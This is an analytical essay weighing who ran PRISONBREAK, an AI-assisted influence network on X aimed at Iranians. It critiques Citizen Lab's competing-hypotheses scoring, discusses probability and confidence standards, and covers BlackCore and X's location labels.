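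An earlier report, Palestine News Network's *حسابات مرتبطة بحملة ضد النظام الإيراني تروّج لنتنياهو* (2026), describes accounts promoting Netanyahu that had previously been part of an influence campaign against Iran. If that campaign was the Pahlavi project, the Netanyahu posts would fit the complaints of the project's sources about having to promote a Likud minister. If it was PRISONBREAK, the posts would be new evidence about who controlled the network's 53 accounts.

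Ilnai had asked O. whether anyone could turn the branch's tools on friendly countries, or on Israel itself. O. replied that they were designed for Iran and Lebanon, and that adapting them to a new country would take at least a year. Accounts posing as grateful Iranians could avoid part of that work by keeping their existing identities and addressing Israelis. But an intelligence agency would take an enormous risk by interfering in its own country's election. A political consultant or a private body close to Likud seems a more likely operator, and real Iranian exiles who admire Netanyahu could have written some of the posts.

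Investigators could easily check how many usernames in the election network match the 53 in Citizen Lab's appendix. A substantial overlap would be strong evidence that the operator had a stake in Israeli politics, making the United States and most other governments less likely candidates. Investigators would still need to rule out a sale of the accounts after Citizen Lab exposed them, because a buyer's politics would not show who ran them in June 2025.

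## Comparing Israel, the United States and other governments as suspects

None of the evidence so far identifies an operator by itself, so the attribution depends on comparing suspects. Fittarelli and colleagues considered three: the Israeli government, acting directly or through a contractor (H1), the US government (H2), and the government of some other country (H3). Using Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), they checked ten pieces of evidence against each hypothesis. They rated the likelihood high for Israel, medium-high for the United States and low for any other government.

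### How the method works

Richards Heuer devised ACH for intelligence analysts working on particularly difficult problems. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, collected articles he had written for the CIA's analysts between 1978 and 1986, and the book's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* explains the method. Heuer thought that most analysts begin with the answer they suspect is right, check whether the evidence supports it, and stop looking if it does. They can then overlook the fact that most of the same evidence also supports other answers. ACH makes them consider all the answers together, in eight steps:

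1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with a group of people who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one, including anything that ought to be there but isn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and remove evidence that doesn't help to choose between them.
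5. Go down each column and try to disprove the hypothesis.
6. Check how much the conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence, and what would follow if they were wrong.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones that did badly.
8. Say in advance what new observations would change the conclusion.

Evidence is diagnostic if it fits one hypothesis better than another. Heuer compares evidence that isn't diagnostic to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to help a doctor identify the illness.

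In the fifth step, the analyst counts the marks against each hypothesis, and the one with the fewest is probably the most likely. Marks in its favour matter much less, because anyone can list many facts that fit almost any reasonable theory. Heuer called this count a rough ranking, since some evidence is more important than other evidence, and he wanted the analyst to make the final decision. He also warned that an analyst should not drop a hypothesis for lack of supporting evidence, but keep it until there is evidence against it.

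### What experiments have found

Intelligence organisations in the United States and Britain recommend ACH to their analysts, but there is little evidence that it improves their conclusions. In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested it on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. They randomly chose half to receive a half-day of ACH training and use the method, while the others worked however they liked. All the analysts judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 facts about him and each tribe's share of the population. The researchers calculated that the right answer was the Conda tribe, with a 46% chance, and that the next most likely tribe had a 31% chance.

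Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH chose the right tribe (36%), as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer (33%). The ACH group paid more attention to which facts helped distinguish between the hypotheses. But only three of its members used the tribes' population shares, compared with 13 in the other group. Only five followed Heuer's rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis.

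Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, had already analysed the probabilities that the same 50 people gave. The untrained group's probabilities were slightly more accurate and more coherent, meaning that they came closer to obeying rules such as adding up to 100% across the four tribes. Mandel and his colleagues also criticise the rule of counting only negative marks. Under that rule, a hypothesis strongly supported by four pieces of evidence and strongly contradicted by a fifth would lose to a hypothesis with one piece of evidence weakly for it and one weakly against it.

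These papers describe a single experiment with an artificial puzzle, which isn't enough to establish how well ACH works in real investigations. Because the researchers supplied all four hypotheses, the experiment also couldn't show whether ACH helps people think of suspects they would otherwise miss. The possibility of missed suspects is the main weakness in Citizen Lab's comparison.

Other research on ACH is also discouraging. *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covered six experiments and concluded that the method has little or no overall benefit and may do harm. Mandel co-wrote it, so it isn't fully independent of the British study. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (2026), Otzipka and Volbert asked 159 people with relevant training to act as expert witnesses in a child abuse case. Participants who believed the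 defence had hired them emphasised evidence against the child's statement more than those who believed they were working for the other side. Using ACH made no significant difference to this bias. Otzipka and Volbert also mention earlier research in which some people using ACH counted the same clue twice, a mistake that also affects the PRISONBREAK matrix.

Citizen Lab's use of ACH is therefore not much of a reason to trust its conclusion. However, the matrix is useful because it shows how the researchers interpreted each piece of evidence, so readers who disagree can change a mark and see how that affects the result.

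### The ten pieces of evidence

The table gives the marks that Fittarelli and colleagues published. "Either" means that the evidence could be consistent or inconsistent with the hypothesis.

| Evidence | Israel (H1) | United States (H2) | Another government (H3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1. Prior knowledge of Israeli military action | Consistent | Either | Inconsistent |
| E2. Posts synchronised with Israeli military action | Consistent | Either | Inconsistent |
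| E3. Professional use of AI to make sophisticated videos | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| E4. Consistent use of Persian | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| E5. Explicit calls for an uprising | Consistent | Consistent | Either |
| E6. Coordination with an openly pro-Israel X account | Consistent | Either | Inconsistent |
| E7. Activity began on 19 January 2025, the day before Donald Trump's inauguration | Consistent | Either | Either |
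| E8. Posting times fit a working day in the Middle East | Consistent | Either | Consistent for some governments |
| E9. Similar campaigns at the same time, attributed to Israel | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| E10. Israel's foreign minister shared the Evin video and never retracted it | Consistent | Either | Inconsistent |
| **Total marked inconsistent** | **0** | **1** | **5** |

The researchers note that E8 is "consistent" with H3 only for governments in the Middle East, excluding Iran because the network clearly targeted it.

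### The reasons for the ratings

Israel gets a high rating because all ten pieces of evidence are compatible with Israeli responsibility, but five of them are about Israel's military operations, its foreign minister, its supporters or its other campaigns, which makes the full count less impressive. The list also omits facts that may count against Israel. For example, the network seems to have posted nothing about Evin for the first 35 minutes of the bombing, and the gate video may have appeared on Telegram first. Neither rules out Israel, but Heuer's second step calls for evidence against each hypothesis as well as for it.

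The case for suspecting the United States is that it had the technical ability to run the network, might have known about Israeli operations in advance and might have wanted regime change. Fittarelli and colleagues point out that Trump publicly supported regime change only on 22 June, the day before the Evin strike. The network had been active for five months by then, so an American agency running it would have acted well before the president publicly supported regime change. This timing is a reason to mark E5 as "either" for the United States, although a covert programme need not follow public statements.

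The researchers argue against American responsibility on the grounds that Israel doesn't always tell the United States what it is about to do. US officials seem not to have known beforehand about Israel's attack on Hamas officials in Doha on 9 September 2025. The comparison is weak because Qatar hosts an American air base, which gave Israel an unusually good reason to keep that attack secret from the United States, whereas the United States had joined the war against Iran the day before the Evin strike. But even if American commanders knew that Israel was going to bomb the prison, they would have had to tell the people running fake accounts on X. The information would have had to pass through fewer steps to reach an Israeli influence team.

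The low rating for other governments depends mainly on the operators' apparent foreknowledge of the strike and on how closely their messages followed the Israeli campaign. The researchers also cite the link with the pro-Israel account. This hypothesis (H3) covers many very different countries, so a single set of ratings is hard to interpret. A hostile neighbour of Iran with an office in the same time zone would be a much better suspect than a government on another continent. Still, it is hard to name a third country that would probably have known about the strike in advance, so the low rating seems reasonable if the operators did have foreknowledge.

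### Problems with the scoring

E3 and E4 fit every suspect equally well, so they should have been removed from the matrix under Heuer's fourth step. All three governments could hire Persian speakers, and anybody could use commercial AI tools. Keeping these rows doesn't change the number of marks against any suspect, but it makes the list of evidence for Israel look longer.

A more serious problem is that rows E1 and E2 largely count the same fact twice. E2 is an observation about when the accounts posted, and E1 is a conclusion that the researchers drew mostly from it, since nobody has found a message or document showing that the operators knew about the strike in advance. Heuer allowed analysts to list their deductions alongside evidence, because assumptions often determine the conclusion, but he also told them to go back and question the deductions that mattered most. The researchers do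 so in one sentence, where they judge foreknowledge more likely than fast work without notice, but they don't say how the ratings would change if that judgement were wrong.

Only E9 counts against the United States, and I don't think it should. Israel could have run its own campaigns against Iran even if an American agency ran PRISONBREAK. Those campaigns make Israel a more likely suspect to begin with, but they are consistent with an American operation. E9 also depends on other people's attributions being correct, and the cited example, an advertising campaign apparently recruiting for the Mossad, was attributed on only circumstantial evidence. With E9 marked "either", the United States has no marks against it and ties with Israel.

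The text and the table also disagree about the United States. In the text, Fittarelli and colleagues call the minister's repost (E10), the promotion of a pro-Israel account (E6) and the posting times (E8) "inconsistent with the hypothesis of a U.S. government responsibility", but the table marks all three "either". Following the text would give the United States four marks against it instead of one.

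The marks in the table are more defensible. The posting times make an ordinary office in Washington unlikely, because the network's output began to fall at 11 a.m. Washington summer time. But an American agency could have used staff or contractors in the Middle East. Israel's foreign minister could have shared a convincing video of an Israeli airstrike without knowing who had made it. An American operation to bring down the Iranian government might also have worked with a pro-Israel account that wanted the same thing.

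The last of these explanations would apply to some other governments, and the one about the minister would apply to all of them, because the video could have fooled him whichever country it came from. Yet the table marks his repost "either" for the United States and "inconsistent" for other governments.

The next table shows how these choices affect the number of marks against each suspect.

| Version of the matrix | Israel | United States | Another government |
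|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| E1 and E2 counted as one item | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| E9 marked "either" for the last two suspects | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| E6, E8 and E10 marked against the United States, as in the text | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| The text's marks, with E1 and E2 counted as one item | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Israel has no marks against it in any version, so its place as the leading suspect doesn't depend on the scoring errors. The United States' position is much less stable. It ties with Israel if a reader marks E9 "either", but with the governments that Citizen Lab considers unlikely if the reader instead uses the text's marks and counts E1 and E2 as one item.

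The marks are also too crude to show the best reason for suspecting Israel rather than the United States, which is that Israel certainly knew it was going to bomb Evin, while the United States may or may not have known. E7 may provide another small reason, although the researchers don't mention it. The network became active on Sunday 19 January 2025, an ordinary working day in Israel but part of a holiday weekend in the United States. One date is very weak evidence, and it also fits many of Israel's neighbours.

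### Ratings that cannot all be probabilities

The ratings "high" and "medium-high" make more sense as a ranking of how plausible each explanation seems when considered separately than as probabilities of something like 75% and 60%. Only one of the three hypotheses can be true as Citizen Lab has worded them, so two of their probabilities can't add up to 135%.

If the researchers had given probabilities, they would have had to say how much more likely Israel was than the United States. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that they thought Israel was ten times as likely to be responsible as a third government, and the United States three times as likely. If those were the only possibilities, Israel would have a 71% chance of being responsible, the third government 7%, and the United States 21%, which few people would describe as "medium-high".

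Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to obey the rules of probability, then averaged the results across analysts, which reduced the average error of the estimates by 61%. Citizen Lab's five authors could have done something similar by each writing down their estimates before comparing them. The result would still have depended on whether they had listed all the serious suspects.

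### Suspects missing from the matrix

Every suspect in the matrix is a government. Fittarelli and colleagues' argument from foreknowledge would also apply to private groups, but they don't check any private group against the other evidence.

The comparison leaves out an Iranian opposition group acting on its own behalf. Such a group would have an obvious motive for calling for an uprising and could easily find people who write natural Persian. Its members might also cooperate with a pro-Israel account, since some Iranian exiles openly support Israel. The PRISONBREAK accounts' posting hours during the war would also roughly fit an exile group in Paris, Berlin or Stockholm. Those cities are two hours ahead of UTC in summer, so posting that begins to rise at 06:00 UTC, rises sharply at 07:00 and starts to fall at 15:00 would match an office day there from eight or nine until five.

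Another possibility is a private actor without a state client, such as a rich donor who hired an influence firm. This would explain the prepared accounts and the apparent spending on reposts. It would also cover a case that Citizen Lab's hypotheses leave out. If a body like the one that reportedly paid for the Reza Pahlavi campaign ran PRISONBREAK without government instructions, it would be neither a government agency nor a government contractor.

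The United States and Israel could also have run the network together. The published hypotheses treat the two governments as alternatives, although they were fighting on the same side by the time of the Evin strike. Israel could have supplied the advance knowledge of the strike, and either government could have supplied money or technology.

The marks below are a new scoring of these suspects on Citizen Lab's ten items. "Inconsistent" means the evidence would be surprising if the hypothesis were true.

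| Evidence | Opposition group | Private actor | US and Israel together |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1. Prior knowledge | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| E2. Synchronised posts | Either | Either | Consistent |
| E3. Professional use of AI | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| E4. Use of Persian | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| E5. Calls for an uprising | Consistent | Either | Consistent |
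| E6. Link to a pro-Israel account | Either | Either | Consistent |
| E7. Start on 19 January | Either | Either | Either |
| E8. Working hours | Either | Either | Consistent |
| E9. Similar Israeli campaigns | Either | Either | Consistent |
| E10. The minister's repost | Either | Either | Consistent |
| **Total marked inconsistent** | **1** | **1** | **0** |

Following Citizen Lab's treatment of E9 would add one mark each against the opposition group and the private actor. A stricter reader might also mark E2 against both, because the network published its video of the strike so quickly. Each would then have three marks, still fewer than the five that Citizen Lab gives to other governments.

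An opposition group is therefore a better suspect than most of the governments in H3, and the main evidence against it is E1. E1 counts strongly against it only if the operators knew about the strike in advance, which is an inference. If they didn't, none of the ten items would count strongly against an opposition group.

Other facts make an opposition group less likely, though none is decisive. It would have needed to obtain dozens of accounts that had been idle for more than a year and, if the researchers' suspicion is right, to pay for reposts. Most political groups also want credit for their work, or at least want to promote their own leader, while PRISONBREAK mainly promoted the revolt itself. Supporters of the protest movement would also have had more reason to protect the three singers impersonated in the fake music video, although people living safely abroad can be reckless with other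 people's lives.

A private actor is harder to assess because the category is broad. If whoever ran the network knew about the strike in advance, a donor with no government contacts is an unlikely suspect. A former Israeli intelligence officer running a company might have heard about the strike from a friend, but in that case the private operation would differ little from an official one.

A joint Israeli-American operation fits the evidence as well as Israel acting alone, but the evidence gives no reason to add an American partner. Heuer recommended combining hypotheses that the evidence can't distinguish, so the first hypothesis could say that Israel was involved, with or without American help. Citizen Lab followed the same logic when it put Israeli agencies and their contractors under one heading.

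It is very unlikely that Iran ran the accounts itself, for example to identify people willing to join an uprising. Citizen Lab excludes Iran because it was the target. That does not rule out deception, which is Heuer's main example of a hypothesis that analysts reject too early. But the accounts told Iranians to empty their bank accounts and gather at a prison that Israel had just bombed, which would have been dangerous for a government to encourage in the middle of a war.

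### What the timing is worth in numbers

Heuer mentions a more precise alternative to the marks, which is to ask how probable each piece of evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then shows how far the evidence should change a reader's mind. For two suspects, it can be written as:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if Israel did it / probability of the evidence if an opposition group did it)

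The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose Israel and an Iranian opposition group are the only two suspects, and a reader considers them equally likely (odds of 1 to 1) before looking at the timing of the Evin posts.

| Assumption about the timing | Calculation of the odds | Chance that Israel did it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as likely if Israel did it | 1 × 10 = 10 | 10/11, or 91% |
| The same, but counted twice as E1 and E2 | 1 × 10 × 10 = 100 | 100/101, or 99% |
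| Only twice as likely, because 49 minutes was plenty of time | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2/3, or 67% |

Counting the timing twice raises the result only from 91% to 99%, but it cuts the chance that the opposition group was responsible from one in 11 to one in 101. No new evidence justifies that change. Once a reader has taken account of when the posts appeared, the foreknowledge inferred from those posts should have a likelihood ratio of one, which leaves the odds unchanged.

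The ratios of ten and two correspond roughly to the two earlier estimates of how often an unwarned team would have posted the video in time, one time in 20 and one time in three. The calculation again assumes that a forewarned team would have posted in time nine times out of ten, and that an Israeli influence team had an even chance of being forewarned. With the first estimate, the Israeli team's overall chance of posting in time is 47.5%, against 5% for an unwarned opposition group, a ratio of 9.5. With the second, which seems closer to the truth, the chances are about 62% and 33%, a ratio of 1.9.

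The starting odds also matter. A reader who began with a 75% chance that Israel was responsible, perhaps because of its other campaigns against Iran, would reach 97% with a ratio of ten and 86% with a ratio of two. A reader who began at 25%, because Iranian opposition groups have always wanted an uprising, would reach 77% and 40% with the same ratios. With the higher ratio, both readers would think Israel was probably responsible. With the lower one, they would still disagree and would need other evidence to settle it.

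## How sure the researchers were, who stayed unidentified, and how X and Israel responded

Citizen Lab never gave a numerical probability that Israel was responsible, and readers have formed different impressions of how sure it was. Fittarelli and colleagues judged each question separately, with different degrees of certainty.

| Question | Their answer | Stated certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Is the network coordinated and inauthentic? | Yes | "High confidence" |
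| Did it coordinate with @TelAviv_Tehran? | Yes, at least in part | "Medium confidence" |
| Who ran it? | An Israeli agency or its contractor | "Most likely", with no confidence level |
| Is the attribution conclusive? | No | "We cannot conclusively attribute PRISONBREAK" |

The last two answers are compatible, because an investigator can think one suspect more likely than the others and still lack the records to prove it.

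### Likelihood and confidence

US intelligence agencies have a written standard for expressing uncertainty, *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203. It is a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. It separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement. Confidence depends on the logic and evidence behind an estimate, including the number and quality of sources, and on how well the analyst understands the subject.

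For example, two people might both put the likelihood of a coin landing heads at 50%, though one has tossed it 10,000 times and the other has never seen it. The first has much more confidence in the estimate, and a dozen tosses could easily change the second person's mind.

For likelihood, analysts must choose from two sets of terms with fixed meanings.

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
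| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

US intelligence analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Questions from senior officials had shown confusion about assessments that did so, according to a research brief from the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff. A reader might take "likely, with medium confidence" to mean slightly less than likely, when it means likely, based on middling evidence.

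Citizen Lab doesn't have to follow ICD 203, but comparing its attribution with the directive helps show what is missing. "Most likely" isn't on the directive's scale because it only ranks the suspects. With three suspects, the most likely one could have a probability of just 40%, which would make it more likely than not that somebody else was responsible. The researchers presumably meant more than that, since they also rated the likelihood of Israeli responsibility as "high", but they didn't define "high" either.

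The researchers called it "highly unlikely" that a third party without advance warning could have posted the content in time. This phrase is easier to translate into a probability, since the closest terms in ICD 203 cover 5% to 20%. At 5%, the timing would be 18 times more likely with foreknowledge than without, as calculated earlier, but at 20% it would be only 4.5 times more likely. Two readers who both accept the researchers' wording could therefore give the timing very different weight.

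The researchers gave no confidence level for the attribution, although "cannot conclusively attribute" partly serves as one, because it describes the evidence rather than the odds that the attribution is right. The National Intelligence University brief lists several criteria for setting confidence levels. The first is the quality of the sources, and some guidance also includes the number and nature of the assumptions, the difficulty of the question and the potential for deception. By these criteria, the attribution would hardly deserve high confidence. The researchers had no source inside the operation, relied on an assumption about how quickly a team can make a video, and were studying people who were trying to deceive them. The judgement that the accounts are fake and coordinated deserves much more confidence, because it depends only on the accounts' public behaviour.

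### The key finding and the conclusion

Citizen Lab makes its strongest attribution on the first page of its report, where the last key finding is that the evidence best fits the hypothesis that an Israeli agency, or a closely supervised sub-contractor, "is directly conducting the operation". In the conclusions, Fittarelli and colleagues write that the preparation and timing of the posts suggest "some kind of connection to the Israeli state". They add that an Israeli agency or a private contractor most likely ran the campaign, but repeat that they can't be conclusive.

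"Some kind of connection" covers many more possibilities than "directly conducting", including a private group that received a state grant or an activist whom an Israeli officer had tipped off about the strike. It is also easier to defend, because even if the timing proved that the operators knew about the strike in advance, it would show only that they had access to Israeli plans, not who employed them.

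The caveat "We cannot conclusively attribute" is easy to miss because it first appears on page 43 of the PDF edition and is not among the key findings. Schneier copied only those findings in his blog post and so left the caveat out, though his own one-line summary, "probably conducted by Israel", is a fair paraphrase.

### How other accounts changed the certainty

*Incident 1221* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, reports that the researchers assess "with medium confidence, likely Israeli government or contractor involvement". But Citizen Lab applied "medium confidence" only to the link with @TelAviv_Tehran, so an editor probably moved the phrase from one judgement to the other. The entry also combines a confidence level with a likelihood in one sentence, which ICD 203 forbids. Medium confidence would be a defensible rating for the attribution, but the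 researchers didn't give it that rating.

News outlets more often made the finding sound more certain. CyberScoop used "likely" in its headline but called the network "Israeli-backed" without qualification in its first sentence. Further down, it correctly presented Israeli responsibility as the researchers' belief. IBTimes UK began with "most likely" but, without giving new evidence, ended by calling the operation "one of the first confirmed examples" of a state using such techniques against civilians during a war. It also credited the fake gate video with the 46,000 views that the network's second, edited video received, greatly exaggerating how many people saw the original post.

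Even Citizen Lab was less careful outside the report. It titled its web page about Fittarelli's podcast interview "Israeli Disinfo Operations", though the text on the page uses the more cautious "Israel-linked".

The Israeli outlet Ynetnews was more careful about the overall finding. Its article *How an alleged Israeli AI influence campaign attempted to ignite revolution* correctly notes that the report "stops short of definitively attributing the campaign to Israel". But the article also quotes the researchers as writing that the operation was "relatively small for a nation known for its cyber and intelligence capabilities", and says they thought an Iranian opposition group might have run it, or that Iranian intelligence might have done so as a trap for dissidents. Neither the quotation nor those two suspects appear in Citizen Lab's report, where the alternatives to Israel were the United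 States and another government. The material could have come from an interview, but without a second source it shouldn't count as the researchers' view. The argument about scale is also weak, because a country with a large intelligence service can still run small projects or hire a small firm.

Citizen Lab found only that the accounts' posting times fit a Middle Eastern working day, but Ynetnews and IBTimes UK state that the accounts posted during Israeli working hours. This change makes the posting times look like independent evidence of an Israeli operator.

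### What stayed unknown

Fittarelli and colleagues were unable to identify:

- The Israeli agency, if there was one.
- The contractor, if there was one.
- The people who wrote the posts and made the videos, or how many of them there were.
- The email domain that about half the accounts shared.
- The AI tools. They name two services that they used to detect AI-generated content, Image Whisperer and Hive, but not the programs that the operators used to make it.
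- Whoever paid for the suspected purchased engagement, and the firm that sold it.

An answer to one of these questions could help with others. If the email domain belonged to the operators, its registration records might lead to a company. Identifying the AI tools could be just as useful, because a company that provides a video generator online may keep records of its customers and what they made. AI developers can sometimes help expose a campaign, as in 2024, when OpenAI was one of the companies that flagged the Israeli firm STOIC. This would not work if the operators had run a downloaded model on their own computers.

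### The records that X holds

X could probably answer more of these questions than anyone else outside the operation. It requires an email address or phone number to open an account, and payment details to buy advertising or a subscription. Its servers can also record the IP address from which a user connects.

| Record | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Login addresses | Where the operators connected from, and whether several accounts used the same connection | A virtual private network (VPN) hides the user's real location |
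| Full email addresses | The domain behind the asterisks | A dealer may have created the addresses before selling the accounts |
| Phone numbers | A country and a phone company | Anyone can rent a number in another country |
| Payments | The person or company that paid X to promote posts | Firms that sell reposts take their payments outside X |

The login addresses would probably be the most valuable. A team using dozens of accounts from January 2025 onwards would have had to hide its location at every login, and a single lapse could reveal an office. Login addresses could also help distinguish the operator from an account dealer. If the accounts were registered from one country in 2023 and used from another in 2025, they probably changed hands in between.

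Connection logs could link the accounts even if they used a VPN. Fifty accounts that always switched to the same VPN server within minutes of one another would almost certainly have a common operator, though investigators still wouldn't know where that operator was. X may no longer have all of these logs, because internet companies often delete them after a set period, and almost 18 months have passed since the Evin strike.

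Outside researchers can't see this information. Even with Clemson's access to X data, Fittarelli and his colleagues got no closer to the private records than partly masked email addresses. In their conclusions, they complain that social media companies restrict access to details that are "critical to make conclusive attribution possible".

They are right about the effect, but part of the restriction is justified. If X gave researchers the login addresses and phone numbers of anonymous Persian-language accounts, it would endanger real dissidents, whom the Iranian government wants to identify. X could more safely examine the accounts itself and publish its conclusions without the personal data. Facebook did something similar in 2019, when it announced that it had removed a network run from Israel.

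Other companies also hold relevant records. @TelAviv_Tehran has an Instagram account under the same name, so Meta could check who set it up. Google owns YouTube, where "The War of Life" channel hosted the fake music video, and Telegram hosts the channel that @KarNiloufar linked to. If someone had used the same internet connection for the YouTube channel and for PRISONBREAK accounts, for example, that would confirm the suspected link between them. But no company could make that comparison alone, and Citizen Lab's report mentions notifying only X.

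### BlackCore, a firm that investigators could name

Fittarelli and Scott had much better evidence when they investigated BlackCore, the Israeli influence firm that Citizen Lab described in a September 2026 research note.

BlackCore had advertised under its own name. It described itself as "an elite influence, cyber, and technology company", but removed this description from the internet after Reuters made enquiries (Stargardter, 2026). *Фейки, боты и «правильные» комментарии. BlackCore превратила информационные операции в B2B-сервис*, a Russian-language summary of Citizen Lab's note, reports that the firm promised clients on its website hundreds of "avatars" for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and claimed to control several thousand fake accounts (Antipov, 2026).

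Reporters at Libération examined digital infrastructure linked to the firm BlackCore, including a server and a domain name, and found a web page that asked for donations to a fake Palestinian aid charity. Investigators can search for a readable domain name in registration records and on other websites, but the PRISONBREAK researchers had only a first letter and a row of asterisks.

The most important evidence was an internal report on BlackCore's work in Angola, where the firm apparently gave government employees a course in digital communications. The course began on 19 January 2026 and lasted more than 14 weeks. As part of it, the trainees launched real campaigns, using a fictitious news page called Agita News and fake personas to spread its posts. A spreadsheet called "FB Activity" listed each post's date and link, the Facebook groups to share it in, and the persona responsible.

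This let Citizen Lab compare the firm's records with existing accounts and pages. Of the five names in the spreadsheet, it confirmed with high confidence that two belonged to fake people. Antipov reports that Citizen Lab considered the training programme very likely real, though it could not directly confirm that the course took place or identify the firm's staff or the trainees. It also failed to reach BlackCore for comment.

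The PRISONBREAK researchers had no such document. A spreadsheet listing even a few of the 53 usernames, with dates and links to their posts, would have been better evidence than their entire comparison of suspects, if they could have established who wrote it.

However, naming a firm doesn't necessarily identify its client. Viginum, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, connected BlackCore with a campaign during France's municipal elections in March 2026 but did not establish who had ordered the work. Libération reported that the targets included three left-wing politicians, in Marseille, Toulouse and Roubaix, and that BlackCore did not legally exist under that name. In the PRISONBREAK case, investigators have a suspected client but have not identified a firm.

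The French investigation may still go further, because the Paris prosecutor has opened a case and can ask companies for records that researchers cannot obtain. No comparable case about PRISONBREAK is known. The network targeted Iran, whose prosecutors are unlikely to get cooperation from an American social media company.

In August 2026, Meta described a network from Israel that used AI to write large numbers of comments from automated fake accounts. Citizen Lab thinks BlackCore was probably responsible, but nothing published so far connects BlackCore to PRISONBREAK. A contractor may still have been involved in PRISONBREAK even though Citizen Lab didn't name one in 2025, since a firm that didn't advertise and kept its files private would have been much harder to find.

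### How X and Israel responded

Citizen Lab sent X the list of accounts on 30 September 2025, two days before the date on its report, and had received no reply when it published. That gave X only a short time to examine 53 accounts, so readers can infer very little from the lack of a reply. The press office at Israel's embassy in Washington did not immediately respond when CyberScoop asked for comment that week.

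On 22 November 2025, X introduced "About This Account", a feature that might have given the public some of the missing information. It shows the country or region where an account is based, when the user joined, how often the username has changed and where the user originally installed the app, according to Ynetnews' *X rolls out location tool, unmasks fake Gaza influencer network*.

X, YouTube, Meta and Israeli officials do not appear to have commented publicly on the PRISONBREAK accounts since Citizen Lab published its findings. There are no known reports of whether X suspended the accounts or what locations it displayed for them.

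This silence is not an admission, since intelligence agencies often refuse to comment whether or not an allegation is true, and an embassy's press office would probably know nothing about a covert operation. X also did not respond when Axios (2025) asked about its newly launched location feature. In 2026, the former head of the Mossad's influence branch discussed the branch's work on Iran, but he did not mention this network in his published remarks. An official denial would not have settled much, since a government that ran a covert operation would have reason to deny it.

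In its article about the network, Ynetnews reports that Israeli officials confirmed the Evin strike and suggested that it aimed to encourage political prisoners to escape and to stir up their supporters, which is very close to what the PRISONBREAK accounts were telling people to do. This would be relevant if it were better sourced, but the article doesn't name the officials. The public statements from Katz, Sa'ar and Defrin on the day of the strike were about repression and retaliation, so the reported aim may be the writer's interpretation of the "symbol of oppression" remark.

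X has acted on similar research before. The Jerusalem Post reported that most of the Iranian accounts on X in a Clemson University study had been suspended since its publication. Anyone can open the 53 PRISONBREAK profiles to check whether they have been suspended too. But a suspension would be weak evidence of who ran the accounts, because X prohibits deceptive networks regardless of who is behind them. If the accounts were still online, it could be because nobody at X had dealt with the list.

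### Reading the location labels

The location labels could be misleading. Iran has blocked X since 2009, according to RFE/RL's *New X Feature Exposes Who In Iran Is Bypassing State*, so most Iranians have to use a VPN, which changes the location X detects. A real dissident in Tehran might therefore appear to be in Germany, as might an Israeli operator using a German VPN server.

A label placing an account in Iran would be suspicious. A small number of people there have "white SIM cards", which give them unrestricted internet access, and the location feature exposed some of them. An anonymous opponent of the government would be unlikely to have one. The label could still be wrong or misleading, but it would be a reason to reconsider the theory that Iranian intelligence ran the accounts.

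A location label of "Israel" on X would support Citizen Lab's attribution, especially if it appeared on many of the accounts. Few people in Iran would want to route their connection through an Israeli server, because they could be accused of spying. But investigators would need to see the labels on X itself or in reliable archived copies. Soon after X launched the labels, people spread a claim that the US Department of Homeland Security's account was based in Israel, which Nikita Bier, X's head of product, called misinformation.

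The age of the PRISONBREAK accounts is another problem. X initially displayed the country where each account was created, which could have helped identify whoever registered the network in 2023. It soon removed this information, and Bier told users it was "not 100% for old accounts", Axios reported. The record of where users installed the app may not help much either, because at least three quarters of the network's posts came through X's website.

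Researchers who study covert accounts have warned against relying on the labels alone. Emerson Brooking of the Digital Forensic Research Lab said in a report carried by Michigan Public (2025) that he worried about "people drawing sweeping conclusions" from them. For PRISONBREAK, the pattern across the accounts would be more informative than any single label. Unconnected Iranians using different VPNs would probably appear in many countries, while a team in one office might appear in only one or two.

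Even then, the labels might show where the accounts were based in November 2025 rather than in June. Citizen Lab had published the usernames seven weeks before X launched the feature, which gave the operators time to abandon the accounts, sell them or start connecting from somewhere else.
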